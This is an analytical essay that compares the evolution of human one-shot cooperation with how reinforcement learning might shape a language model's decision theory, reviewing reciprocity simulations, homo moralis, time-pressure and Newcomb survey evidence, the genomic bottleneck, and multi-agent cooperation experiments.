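While two people are both alive, neither can be sure that they won't meet again. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) simulated how selection acts under this uncertainty. Each population had 500 agents and evolved for 10,000 generations. In the examples below, half of the pairs played a single round and half played repeatedly, and a cooperator gave up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner 3. The agents saw an unreliable cue and correctly inferred which kind of game was more likely, but their willingness to act on this belief could evolve. At the start, agents who believed that a game was one-shot almost never cooperated in it.

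In one setting, agents that believed a game was one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. They still evolved to cooperate in 87% of the games they believed were one-shot when repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and in 96% when they lasted ten. With a clearer cue, the belief was wrong only 7% of the time, and agents still cooperated in 47% of these games when repeated games averaged ten rounds. In other simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed could evolve. They became so reluctant to conclude that a game was one-shot that they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

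Under the standard payoffs, mistakenly cooperating in a one-round game loses less than mistakenly defecting in a long one. Suppose a tit-for-tat partner stays for an average of n rounds with probability u, and otherwise the game ends after one round. An agent that always defects gets 2 either way. A cooperator gets 1 if the game ends after one round and an average of n if it continues, so cooperating is better when u(n − 1) is above 1. If n = 10, u must be above 1/9. A causal reasoner who is 85% sure of never seeing the partner again should therefore still cooperate, because the expected payoff is 2.35, compared with 2 for defecting.

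Delton and colleagues call such cooperation "irrational", in quotation marks, because it goes against the agent's best guess about the game. Zimmermann and Efferson examined such models and concluded that the resulting behaviour is consistent with an unbiased rational benchmark and requires no special bias towards cooperation. This makes the behaviour even weaker evidence for a non-causal disposition, since an agent with accurate beliefs and ordinary causal reasoning would do the same.

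A weakness of this explanation is that in the simulations of Delton and colleagues, an agent that decides to defect keeps defecting in every round, even after it becomes clear that the partner is staying. A more flexible agent could defect first and start cooperating if there is a second round. Against tit for tat, this agent earns only 1 less than an immediate cooperator in a repeated game (n − 1 instead of n) and 1 more in a one-shot game. With the figures above, it averages 3.05, against 2.35 for cooperating from the start. But if partners never forgive a defection, defecting first earns at most 2, and immediate cooperation is best again. So the chance of a later meeting can explain tipping abroad only if first impressions are also hard to repair.

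Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, rejected the idea that people cooperate in one-shot encounters because they might meet again, and proposed that reciprocity under this uncertainty could instead explain the psychology of following norms. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that a person at an airport loses a little by being kind to a stranger they never meet again, but much more by being unkind to one who turns up again. This is a good reason for caution only if an early slight would do damage that an apology the next day could not mend.

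### Whether repetition is enough

All of these explanations rest on the assumption that repeated games produce cooperation. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, argue that repetition alone doesn't reliably do so. Their agents choose how much of an endowment to give a partner, and every gift doubles in value. Partners take turns over 100 interactions, each responding to the other's latest gift. If agents can only match, exceed or fall short of what they received, cooperation evolves under a wide range of conditions.

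Cooperation collapses when agents can also use what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, giving back more than they received after a small gift and less after a large one. At first, generous agents who exceed what they receive take over the population. Once everyone gives nearly everything, there is no room to exceed a gift, so the strength of an agent's disposition to do so hardly matters. That disposition drifts at random until ambiguous agents can invade. Agents who always give back less then displace them, and little cooperation remains. Raising the number of interactions to 1,000, or making gifts quadruple in value, barely changed the result.

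Competition between groups by itself also failed to produce high levels of cooperation in most conditions. It worked only if few individuals migrated, small differences in resources decided the contests, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until it had to compete. But when Efferson and colleagues combined group competition with repetition inside groups, high levels of cooperation evolved under many conditions, even when only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies was between groups.

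They compared these predictions with the behaviour of Ngenika and Perepka people in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, who played the game once. First movers gave more to partners from their own group than to outsiders. Second movers tended to give more than the first mover had if both were from the same group, and less if the first mover was an outsider. Only the combined model regularly predicts this pattern. However, two groups from one region can't establish what happened to the whole species, and the researchers expect many details of ancestral social life to remain unknown.

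If they are right, the usual explanation based on return favours is incomplete, but this helps the human precedent less than it might seem to. In the combined model, a generous agent still benefits because its partners respond with larger gifts, and competition between groups mainly keeps this arrangement from breaking down. A causal reasoner in such a group would therefore have good reason to cooperate with its other members. It would have less reason to cooperate with outsiders, and people did give less to outsiders.

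### Training episodes

A language model in reinforcement learning has no neighbours in this sense unless a developer provides them. If it betrays a partner and meets a copy of that partner in the next episode, neither remembers what happened, so the partner can't retaliate. Weight updates may have changed both slightly, but the partner isn't responding to the betrayal as a tit-for-tat player would. For a causal reasoner, then, the chance of another round across episodes is zero.

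Developers can put repeated play inside an episode. If the reward counts all the rounds, early defections lower it, much as they lowered our ancestors' fitness. But the episode ends, and the model may be able to tell when. In a game of exactly ten rounds against tit for tat, constant cooperation earns 10 and constant defection earns 2, but cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round earns 11. If the partner also learns to defect in the last round, the model's choice in the ninth round no longer affects the tenth, so it earns more by defecting there too, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. A random ending avoids this because there is always some chance of another round.

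Real one-shot games are also easier to create in training than they were to find in ancestral life. In the simulations of Delton and colleagues, an agent that treated a meeting as the last could be badly wrong. If a model meets each partner once per episode and is rewarded only for that meeting, treating it as the last is never a mistake, and nothing in the reward favours caution about meeting again.

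The cost of deliberation may differ too. In the example of Bear and colleagues, deliberation can cost as much as cooperation, which is why the habit survives in one-shot games. Suppose that written reasoning has a lower cost for a language model, spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. At p = 0.5, deliberating is worth 0.5, more than it ever costs, so the agent would always deliberate and never cooperate in a one-shot game. At p = 0.9, it would still cooperate in half of one-shot games, compared with 90% under the original costs. Gradient training needn't reach the same equilibrium as natural selection, but the example suggests that lower deliberation costs reduce the one-shot cooperation that such habits produce.

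Reputation likewise exists in training only if someone arranges it. An environment can show a model records of its partners' past conduct, or let later partners see what the model did earlier in the episode. If testers catch a model cheating its partners, the developer may penalise cheating when training the next version. This is more like a breeder choosing which animals to keep than a neighbour refusing to share food. The penalty doesn't change the reward in the original episode, so a causal reasoner that cares only about that reward has no reason to consider the penalty. After release, memory that lasts between conversations can create real repeated interactions, but these change the weights only if the developer trains on them.

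How far training resembles ancestral life therefore depends on details that the developers of leading language models generally don't publish, such as what share of episodes involve other agents, whether those agents are copies of the model, how often partners meet again within an episode, and whether the reward counts later rounds. Without this information, outsiders can't estimate p for any of these systems. If a released model cooperates with strangers, they can't tell whether training rewarded cooperation in repeated games or the model learned it from text by people who dealt with the same neighbours repeatedly.

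## Whether humans inherited a goal, a habit or a rule of choice

Selection could have made people cooperate in one-shot dilemmas by changing their goals, or by giving them a habit or a non-causal rule of choice. A person with a changed goal cares about the partner or about fairness, and reasons causally about how to act on that. A person with a habit cooperates because cooperating usually benefits people who meet again. A person with a non-causal rule may want only their own payoff, but treats their move as evidence of what a similar partner will do. Only the rule of choice bears directly on decision theory, because someone with the goal or the habit can still follow causal decision theory whenever they reason.

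### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different choices when the partner's move is already known, when there is time to think, and when the partner is a copy of the chooser.

| What people inherited | Partner's move is known | More time to think | Partner is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of helping others | Still cooperate | Little change | Cooperate as with anyone they like as much |
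| Goal of fairness | Cooperate only with a cooperator | Little change | Cooperate if they expect the copy to |
| Habit from repeated games | Cooperate less if the news makes them think | Cooperate less | Little change |
| Evidential rule | Defect | No decline | Cooperate if they see the resemblance |

Under the standard payoffs, someone who values their partner's payoff more than half as much as their own cooperates whatever the partner does, so learning the partner's move doesn't change their choice. An evidential reasoner defects once they know the partner's move, because their own choice is no longer evidence about it. A policy-level theory can still recommend cooperating with a partner who is known to have cooperated, if the partner did so only because they foresaw this response, just as it recommends that the traveller pay the driver.

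Researchers cannot give a human subject an exact copy to play against, and affection could explain why real twins cooperate. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that vary how long subjects have to think or that reveal the partner's move.

### Selection on what people want

Economists model a changed goal by separating what individuals pursue from what helps them reproduce. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992, individuals choose rationally given their preferences, but their reproductive success depends on a separate set of payoffs. Preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. According to *Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman, 2004), selection can favour people who don't try to maximise their own fitness, because their preferences affect how opponents play. This effect usually requires opponents to know something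 about those preferences.

Suppose some people enjoy mutual cooperation so much that they want to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate back, while everyone else is selfish. If preferences are visible, two such people can cooperate and get 1 each, while all other pairs defect and get 0, so the cooperative preference spreads. If preferences are invisible and these people cooperate with everyone, selfish people displace them, just as defectors displace cooperators when partners meet at random. Norman also models an intermediate case where agents receive imprecise signals of each other's leanings, and finds that a range of cooperative leanings can persist in prisoner's dilemmas that aren't too severe.

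Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences completely private but let similar individuals meet more often than chance. They allowed almost any preferences to compete, and found that selection favours a type they call homo moralis. Its utility from playing x against a partner who plays y is

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where π is the material payoff. The first part is the individual's payoff given what the partner does. The second is the payoff the individual would get if the partner did the same as they do, and κ, the degree of morality, is the weight on it. At κ = 0 the individual is selfish, and at κ = 1 they do whatever would be best if everyone did it. The stable value of κ equals the assortment between types when mutants are rare, which is 1/2 for siblings.

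In the proof, a rare mutant that plays x among residents who play y meets another mutant with probability r and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − r)π(x, y) + rπ(x, x). This is the utility of homo moralis with κ = r. Residents with that utility already play the strategy that maximizes it, so a mutant cannot do better.

With the standard payoffs, homo moralis gets 2κ − 1 more utility from cooperating than from defecting, so it cooperates when κ is above 1/2. Selection acting directly on behaviour gave the same threshold for r. In Alger and Weibull's own example, the payoffs are 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for a lone defector and 2 for a lone cooperator. With these payoffs, homo moralis always defects up to κ = 1/4 and always cooperates from κ = 2/3. Between those values, it cooperates with a probability that rises with κ.

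The utility of homo moralis has the same form as the EDT agent's expected payoff, with κ in place of the correlation. But the formula describes what homo moralis wants, which it pursues by responding optimally to what partners are likely to do. Selection can therefore build the correlation between partners into people's goals and leave their reasoning causal. In a game with simultaneous moves, an observer might be unable to tell such a person from an evidential reasoner. The two could act differently if they saw the partner's move before choosing. If homo moralis applies its formula only to the move it has to make, it still cooperates when κ is above 1/2, while the evidential reasoner defects.

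Homo moralis also differs from an altruist. Alger and Weibull describe a game, suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who picks the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose a visitor arrives in a country where everyone picks the first action and so gets nothing. An altruistic visitor would pick the second action to give the host 2, and a selfish visitor would pick it to get 1. A visitor with κ = 1 would choose at random, because that would be best if everybody did it, and so would help the hosts only half the time.

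A later paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, gives a counterexample to the central theorem and a way to repair the theorem. It also shows that if populations can settle on mixed strategies, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as the preference of some ordinary altruist. This dispute is about which goal selection favours, and a causal reasoner could have either goal.

Goals of this kind explain cooperation best where assortment was high. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral in the family and quite selfish in an anonymous market. When people can see who belongs to which group, their simplest model predicts no morality towards other groups. That prediction is consistent with the smaller gifts to outsiders in the Papua New Guinea experiments, but it doesn't explain why people cooperate with anonymous strangers in a laboratory, unless they treat the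 other participants as group members.

*Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) reports experiments in which people decided once, anonymously, whether to give money towards a shared bonus, which the group received only if enough members gave. Only people who kept their money cited selfish reasons. When group members could talk beforehand, they contributed at high rates. Caporael and colleagues suggest that life in small groups selected for motives to join groups and stay in them. However, people's own accounts are weak evidence of what caused their choices. Someone who says that giving was the right thing to do might be describing a goal, a habit, or a feeling that others like them would give too.

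### Time pressure and the habit of cooperating

If one-shot cooperation is a habit, thinking should reduce it, as it does in Bear and Rand's model. David Rand tested this in 2016 with a meta-analysis of 67 studies and 17,647 participants, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*. The studies pushed people towards intuition or deliberation, for instance by setting a time limit or making them wait. In the 51 studies where cooperating was never in a person's own interest, people cooperated 17.3% more when experimenters promoted intuition. In the 16 where cooperating could benefit the cooperator, Rand found no significant difference.

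Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, had already found that the effect depends on who is playing. They recruited 963 Americans online to play in groups of four and gave each person 40 cents, some of which they could contribute to a common pool that the experimenters multiplied and split equally. In one version they doubled the pool, so a contributor got back only half of what they put in. Some participants had at most ten seconds to decide, while others had to wait at least ten.

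In this version, time pressure had no significant effect overall, but it raised contributions by about 12 cents among people who had never played such games and who trusted others more than the median participant did. Only 15% of participants were new to these games, so this result rests on few people. In another version, the experimenters multiplied the pool by six, so that contributing was profitable for the contributor. Time pressure again made no significant difference.

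Rand and Kraft-Todd expected this pattern. They argue that people adopt whatever works in daily life as an automatic response, so only those who live among cooperative people should cooperate automatically, and experience with one-shot games should weaken that response. If they are right, people need not have inherited the habit of cooperating, only the ability to form habits.

A larger test found little support for the effect of time pressure. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 preregistered replications of one of Rand's early experiments. Across all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait. They contributed about 10 points more when the analysis included only people who kept to their time limits. But about two-thirds of those under time pressure had missed the deadline,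 and those who met it may have been more cooperative to begin with. The replication is therefore better evidence against a causal effect of time pressure than for one, though a ten-second limit that most people miss isn't a strong test of intuition.

Even a reliable effect would not settle what the human precedent shows. Deliberation could be overriding either a habit or an instinct to treat similar people's choices as linked to one's own. The first premise requires the second kind of disposition. To tell the two apart, experimenters would have to vary both how similar the partner seems and how long people have to decide.

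### Cooperating only when the partner's move is unknown

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that subjects playing the prisoner's dilemma cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the other player's move.

Causal reasoners with stable goals could not produce these figures, even if they were altruists or cared about fairness. For such a person, the value of cooperating with someone whose move is unknown is an average of its values in the two known cases. Someone who would defect in both known cases must therefore defect when the move is unknown. So at most 19% of choices in the unknown case (3% plus 16%) could have been cooperative. At least 18 percentage points of the cooperation need another explanation.

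EDT predicts this pattern for someone who thinks the other player is similar enough. But a habit could produce the same pattern if learning the other's move prompts people to stop and work out their best response. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people often fail to think through each possibility separately. They also proposed that people engage in quasi-magical thinking, acting as though their choice could influence the other player without actually believing it. People still defected 63% of the time when they didn't know the other's move, so an evidential rule, if people have one, did not determine most of their choices.

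Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem in which a fictitious computer program made the prediction from an existing database. They meant this to rule out the idea that a choice could affect an earlier prediction. Still, 65% took only one box.

The philosopher Dilip Ninan doubts that such choices reveal an evidential rule. As *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports, he points out that people don't have the same intuition in medical cases like the smoking lesion, although the evidential and causal relations are similar. He also suggests that one-boxers may think there is a small chance that their choice affects what is in the box. When the prizes are a million dollars and a thousand, a chance of just over 1 in 1,000 is enough for even CDT to recommend taking one box.

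### How common explicit causal reasoning is

Surveys on Newcomb's problem test the second premise, that explicit reasoners reason causally, most directly because concern for a partner can't influence the answers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews earlier polls of lay people and adds two new studies. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes the 2020 survey of professional philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the overall figures for that survey, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives those for decision theorists. *Philosophers and atheists break for two-boxing* gives the 2009 figures for undergraduates.

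| Group | Number | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| Lay people, first new study | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| Lay people, second new study | 92 | 34% | 66% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |

The two new studies of lay people gave opposite results for almost the same problem. In both, a game-show host offers $1,000, and a machine has already sent $1 million to the contestant's bank account if it predicted that the contestant would refuse the offer. Refusing corresponds to taking one box. Only the second study told participants that the machine bases its prediction on information it collected before the show. It also asked them what they would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas the first had asked only about correct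 predictions, and it recruited people from a different website.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes most of the reversal to the extra questions. It proposes that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal, and that thinking about a wrong prediction stops them from doing so by making it clear that the money is already either there or not. If so, many one-boxers reason causally from a mistaken picture of the situation. But both studies excluded about 71% of their participants, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks, so the results describe an unusually careful minority. The extra questions may also have pushed people towards taking the money, just as the questions in the first study may have pushed them towards refusing it.

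The same studies show that people can choose as CDT recommends without endorsing it. A causal decision theorist takes the thousand but would rather learn that they had refused it, because refusing is a sign that the million is in the account. Participants imagined waking up unable to remember their choice and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the second study, 56 of the 61 people who took the thousand preferred to learn that they had taken it. They chose as CDT recommends but didn't draw the distinction between good news and good effects that its defenders rely on.

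Even among professional philosophers, causal reasoning about this problem is less common than the second premise suggests. Fewer than a quarter of all respondents to the 2020 survey favoured taking both boxes, counting the 714 who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists are the only group in the table with a large majority for taking both boxes.

The gap between undergraduates and specialists fits the view that two-boxing is a product of culture and training. Undergraduates were split almost evenly, 40 against 35, with most of the rest undecided or unfamiliar with the problem, while specialists favour two boxes by more than three to one. But people who already find causal reasoning convincing may be more likely to become decision theorists, and a survey taken at one time can't separate this from the effect of teaching. Specialists may also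 have understood the problem better. In the second lay study, two-thirds of people recruited online favoured taking the thousand, so people can reach that choice without a course in decision theory.

Training therefore explains why people endorse CDT as a theory better than it explains why they sometimes choose as it recommends. People seem able to reason causally or evidentially about such cases, and which way they reason depends on how someone presents the problem and what they have learned. This makes the second premise weak evidence about what evolution built. A decision theorist who defends two-boxing learned the argument from other people, much as a language model can learn it from text.

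## Selecting genomes that build learners and updating a policy directly

Teaching and experience can strongly influence how people reason because natural selection acts on reasoning only indirectly, through genes that shape the brain. Those genes also influence the brain's reward signals, such as the pleasure of eating or of being liked, and which things it learns faster than others. A gene can spread because of the average effect of all the choices it influences over a lifetime, but selection never acts on a single choice or the thoughts behind it.

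### How much a genome can specify

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the size of the human genome with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and each carries at most 2 bits, for a total of at most about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, a little less than Zador's figure of "at least six orders of magnitude".

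The genome of a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections can specify every connection. The human genome can only contain rules for growing connections, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

The genomic bottleneck prevents a genome from listing every neural connection, but it still allows complicated innate behaviour. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes the information needed to describe a structure from the information needed to generate it. A fractal such as a Julia set would take infinitely many bits to describe point by point, yet a short formula generates it. Zador's examples of innate behaviour include deer mice, which dig burrows typical of their species even when raised by foster mothers of another species.

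An innate rule of choice is therefore possible in principle, and the formulas for CDT and EDT are both very short. The difficulty is more likely in applying them. Applying an evidential rule requires a concept such as "a partner who reasons as I do", and a brain learns such concepts in a form that genes can't specify in advance. Genes can probably more easily attach a reward to simple cues, such as a face familiar from childhood or a sign of approval. If so, selection could shape people's goals and habits more easily than their decision theory.

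### Selection among ways of choosing

One brain chooses in many kinds of situation, so selection compares ways of choosing by their average results. Suppose a share s of encounters are with clones, who always act alike, and the rest are with strangers, a fixed share of whom cooperate. With the standard payoffs, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting against a clone and 1 less against a stranger. An individual who always cooperates therefore earns s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, more on average than one who always defects. An individual who cooperates only with clones earns s more than one who always defects, minus whatever it loses in time and attention by telling clones from strangers.

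Suppose s is 0.7, so that cooperating is better in 70% of encounters and defecting is better in the rest. A constant cooperator then averages 0.4 more than a constant defector. If telling the two kinds of encounter apart reduces the payoff by 0.4, an individual that does so averages only 0.3 more than the constant defector, and selection favours indiscriminate cooperation. If the reduction is only 0.1, that individual averages 0.6 more, and selection favours discrimination.

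An individual might cooperate selectively because it follows an evidential rule, cares about its clones, or habitually helps anyone who looks like a relative. If all three dispositions lead to the same number of offspring, selection doesn't favor any of them over the others. They lead to different behavior only in situations that were too rare to affect selection, such as meeting an unrelated stranger who reasons exactly as the individual does. An individual following the evidential rule cooperates with this stranger, while individuals with the other two dispositions defect. Neither response departs from what selection favored, because selection never favored any behavior in that situation. AI training can also fail to favor one decision procedure over others that perform equally well.

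### What a gradient update changes

If a language model writes out its reasoning before acting, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the action, so a gradient update can change both. The next update then starts from the updated weights. A child, by contrast, inherits none of the neural connections its parents formed by learning, so it has to learn for itself what they learned.

This reflects how developers currently train networks, which they could change. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes algorithms that imitate the genomic bottleneck, including one in which a small "genomic" network generates the weights of a larger one. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* reports that such a bottleneck biases a network towards simple circuit patterns that it can reuse and adapt when its environment changes.

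The bottleneck may also affect whether a system has a single decision procedure. The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that evolution favours mechanisms with short descriptions because they have to fit in a genome. "Consider the options, predict how each would turn out and pick the best" has a short description but takes a lot of computation to carry out. Gradient training usually works with a fixed amount of computation and a very large number of weights, so the pressure towards short descriptions is weaker, and it may produce a large collection of specialised responses instead. Such a network might cooperate in some kinds of dilemma and defect in others without following any decision theory.

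The essay allows that training could still produce search where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomised mazes. One commenter thought it overestimated the bottleneck, because searching for good plans seems central to what humans can do. The essay also dates from 2022, before language models routinely wrote long chains of reasoning. These models often compare options in their text, so the argument now applies better to their unwritten computations than to their behaviour as a whole.

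### Rival ways of matching the two processes

The human precedent treats gradient training as the counterpart of evolution, but there are at least two other ways to match them.

| Counterpart of gradient training | Counterpart of the other human process | What the human case would then be evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Lifetime learning corresponds to adaptation within an episode | Whether a learner's rule of choice departs from what built the learner |
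| Lifetime learning | Evolution corresponds to the developers' choice of architecture and reward | Whether people's rules of choice depart from what their own experience rewarded |
| Evolution and lifetime learning together | None | How the two jointly shape choices, with no separate lesson from either |

The first mapping is common in writing about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* calls humans and evolution the standard example of an outer process that produces a system that searches for good options itself. Critics of the analogy prefer the second mapping because they think evolution mostly set up the brain's reward signals and learning mechanism, as a developer chooses a reward function and an architecture. Lifetime learning then uses feedback on choices to change the connections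 that compute them, which is much closer to what a gradient update does.

Zador defends the third mapping. Animals have two nested processes, an outer loop of evolution over generations and an inner loop of learning within a life. An artificial network that starts without innate structure has to get from training what an animal gets from both. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

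The second mapping changes what the human case shows about decision theory. Suppose a person learns by trial and error, playing the dilemma once with each of a long series of strangers. Defecting earns 1 more on average, so the person learns to defect. If the same person plays repeatedly with partners who return favours, they learn to cooperate. A causal reasoner would make the same choice as the learner in each case. Hardly anyone plays against a copy of themselves, so experience almost never rewards people for treating their own choice as evidence about a copy's. A person who reasons causally has therefore not departed from what their learning rewarded, so such people are no longer an example for the third premise of the human precedent.

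People sometimes act against their own reward signals. Someone may refuse an addictive drug that they know would be intensely rewarding because they care more about other things. Lifetime learning can evidently produce goals that differ from the reward signals that shaped them. But this person is still reasoning causally about what the drug would do to them, so the example shows a departure from the reward signals in their goals, not in their decision rule.

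Defenders of the first mapping can reply that, however many levels there are, any process that judges a system by its results in a limited range of situations will rate many possible systems equally, and most of these will behave differently in other situations. This seems right, and the example with clones illustrates it. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the human precedent does. It gives a reason to be unsure how a trained system will choose in unfamiliar dilemmas, but no reason to expect a move from evidential to causal reasoning or the reverse.

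The mappings also differ in how closely the outer process can supervise the inner one. A human brain makes an enormous number of small adjustments between one generation and the next, and evolution can't intervene in any of them. Developers can stop a training run, examine the model's choices and change the reward. This gives them a chance to correct an unwanted rule of choice as it emerges, if they notice it.

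None of the mappings fits perfectly. A language model's pretraining on human text resembles cultural learning more than it resembles evolution or trial and error, and people also get much of their explicit reasoning about dilemmas from culture. For reinforcement learning, the second mapping seems the closest, because feedback on particular choices changes whatever produced them.

### Learners inside trained models

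Even so, training can also build a learner. In in-context learning, a trained model adapts to what it reads within an episode without any change to its weights. A language model that sees a few examples of a new task in its prompt will often do the task better, and one that plays several rounds with a partner can work out how the partner behaves. Training produces the algorithm that carries out this adaptation, but that algorithm needn't resemble the training algorithm. This restores some of the two-level structure that the human precedent needs, particularly in models that reason at length before acting. But a training update can act on the text of the model's reasoning, whereas selection can't write what an organism learned into its genes.

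Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied learners of this kind in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and 100 rounds per episode. The agents were small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and they saw the whole history of the episode. They played half of their episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, defined by five randomly drawn numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

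The researchers used two training methods. The first was a standard form of reinforcement learning that makes successful actions more likely. In the second, a network learned to predict the whole record of a game, including its own moves. The agent then used these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead after each possible move, and shifted its choices towards the moves that led to better results in the simulations. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

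The agents cooperated only when they met varied partners and were not told whom they faced. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so that learning agents met only each other, the agents ended up defecting. They also ended up defecting when the researchers kept the varied partners but told each agent at the start of the episode whether it faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and which fixed strategy it was. In both variations, agents did not need to work out from the history whom they were playing. Weis and colleagues conclude that having to work this out made cooperation possible.

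They tested each step of their explanation separately. First, they trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its partner and move to the best response within an episode. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, rewarding its partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile while keeping most of the gains. It earned about 0.9 per round with the prediction-based method and about 1.25 with the standard one.

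In a simple example of extortion, the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. After the first round, a partner who always cooperates averages 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per round, while one who always defects gets 0. A partner who adapts will therefore cooperate. The extortioner then averages 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

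In the last step, Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other. In the example above, each act of cooperation loses 1 now and gains an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the next round, so each extortioner has a reason to cooperate more. In the experiment, agents trained with the prediction-based method moved to cooperation, both within episodes and over training. Agents trained with the standard method also did so at first, but some later collapsed into defection, depending on the random starting conditions.

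This work builds on *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), in which the adapting partner was an ordinary reinforcement learner whose weights changed between episodes. The other agent saw many episodes in a row, and its training credited each action with rewards in later episodes, including those that came from changing what the partner learned. An agent that betrays its partner can lose reward in a later episode because the partner updates in response to the betrayal. Weis and colleagues got a similar effect within a single episode by replacing the partner's weight updates with in-context learning.

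The agents in these experiments contain a learner that differs from the algorithm that trained it, but the learner mostly does what the reward favours. Against a fixed strategy it looks for the best response, and against another learner it cooperates because cooperation brings more cooperation in later rounds. Causal reasoning is enough to justify both behaviours. The experiments therefore show that a two-level structure can arise in training, but they do not show that the inner level follows a different decision theory. They also used only one game and networks far smaller than a language model. A more capable agent might exploit the fixed length of 100 rounds by defecting near the end, which could unravel the cooperation.

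### How a predictive learner could depart from its training

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from an overlapping group, describes an inner procedure that would reason evidentially. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Because they are uncertain about their own policy, considering an action changes what they expect similar agents to do. They choose the action with the best predicted outcome, which leads them to cooperate with a copy in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The paper contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to do better on past data.

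Training could strengthen a different action from the one an agent would choose by planning. Suppose a network has learned from records of one-shot games between pairs of copies, in which each player gains 2 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. In half of the pairs both copies cooperated 90% of the time, and in the other half both cooperated 10% of the time. The network now replaces one player without being told which kind of pair it is in. If it cooperates, it is probably in a cooperative pair, so it predicts that its copy cooperates with probability 0.82. If it defects, the prediction is 0.18. The expected payoff is therefore 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64 for cooperating and 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 for defecting, so an agent that relies on these predictions cooperates. But in either kind of pair, a player who switches to defection while the copy's policy stays the same gains 1 on average.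 A training method that compares actions while holding the copy's policy fixed would therefore strengthen defection, even though the agent's own planning would lead it to cooperate.

The disagreement might not last. Once the network has seen enough of its own behaviour to know which kind of pair it is in, its planning also favours defection, as it did for the EDT agent that knew its own cooperation rate. This kind of in-context evidential procedure therefore favours cooperation only while the agent is uncertain about itself, and longer experience tends to remove that uncertainty.

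Other departures could be more stable. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can be trapped by a belief it never tests. If it treats any deviation from its usual policy as evidence that it is in a world with very low rewards, it will keep to that policy and never discover its mistake. They show that for any deterministic policy, some set of beliefs would make an agent keep to it. This result applies to agents that rely on their own predictions without exploring enough. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model try various actions, which would show some of these beliefs to be false.

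It is unclear how far the theory applies to existing systems. The most general agents it describes are impossible to compute, and its guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. Meulemans and colleagues note that language models also predict both actions and observations, but that developers train them with gradient updates on separate episodes rather than by exact Bayesian reasoning over one continuous life. Weis and colleagues' prediction-based agents approximate the theory in practice, but they still defected when they trained only against another learner. Any evidential connection they found between their own moves and their partner's was not enough to sustain cooperation without varied partners.

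### Testing for a departure

Researchers would need to know what training rewarded in the situation they test to show that an in-context procedure departs from it. If a model never played against copies in training and then cooperates with one, it has only extended what it learned to a new case. A clear test would train the model on games against copies, using an algorithm known to strengthen defection in those games, until its behaviour stopped changing. If the model still cooperated with copies, its in-context procedure would have departed from what training rewarded.

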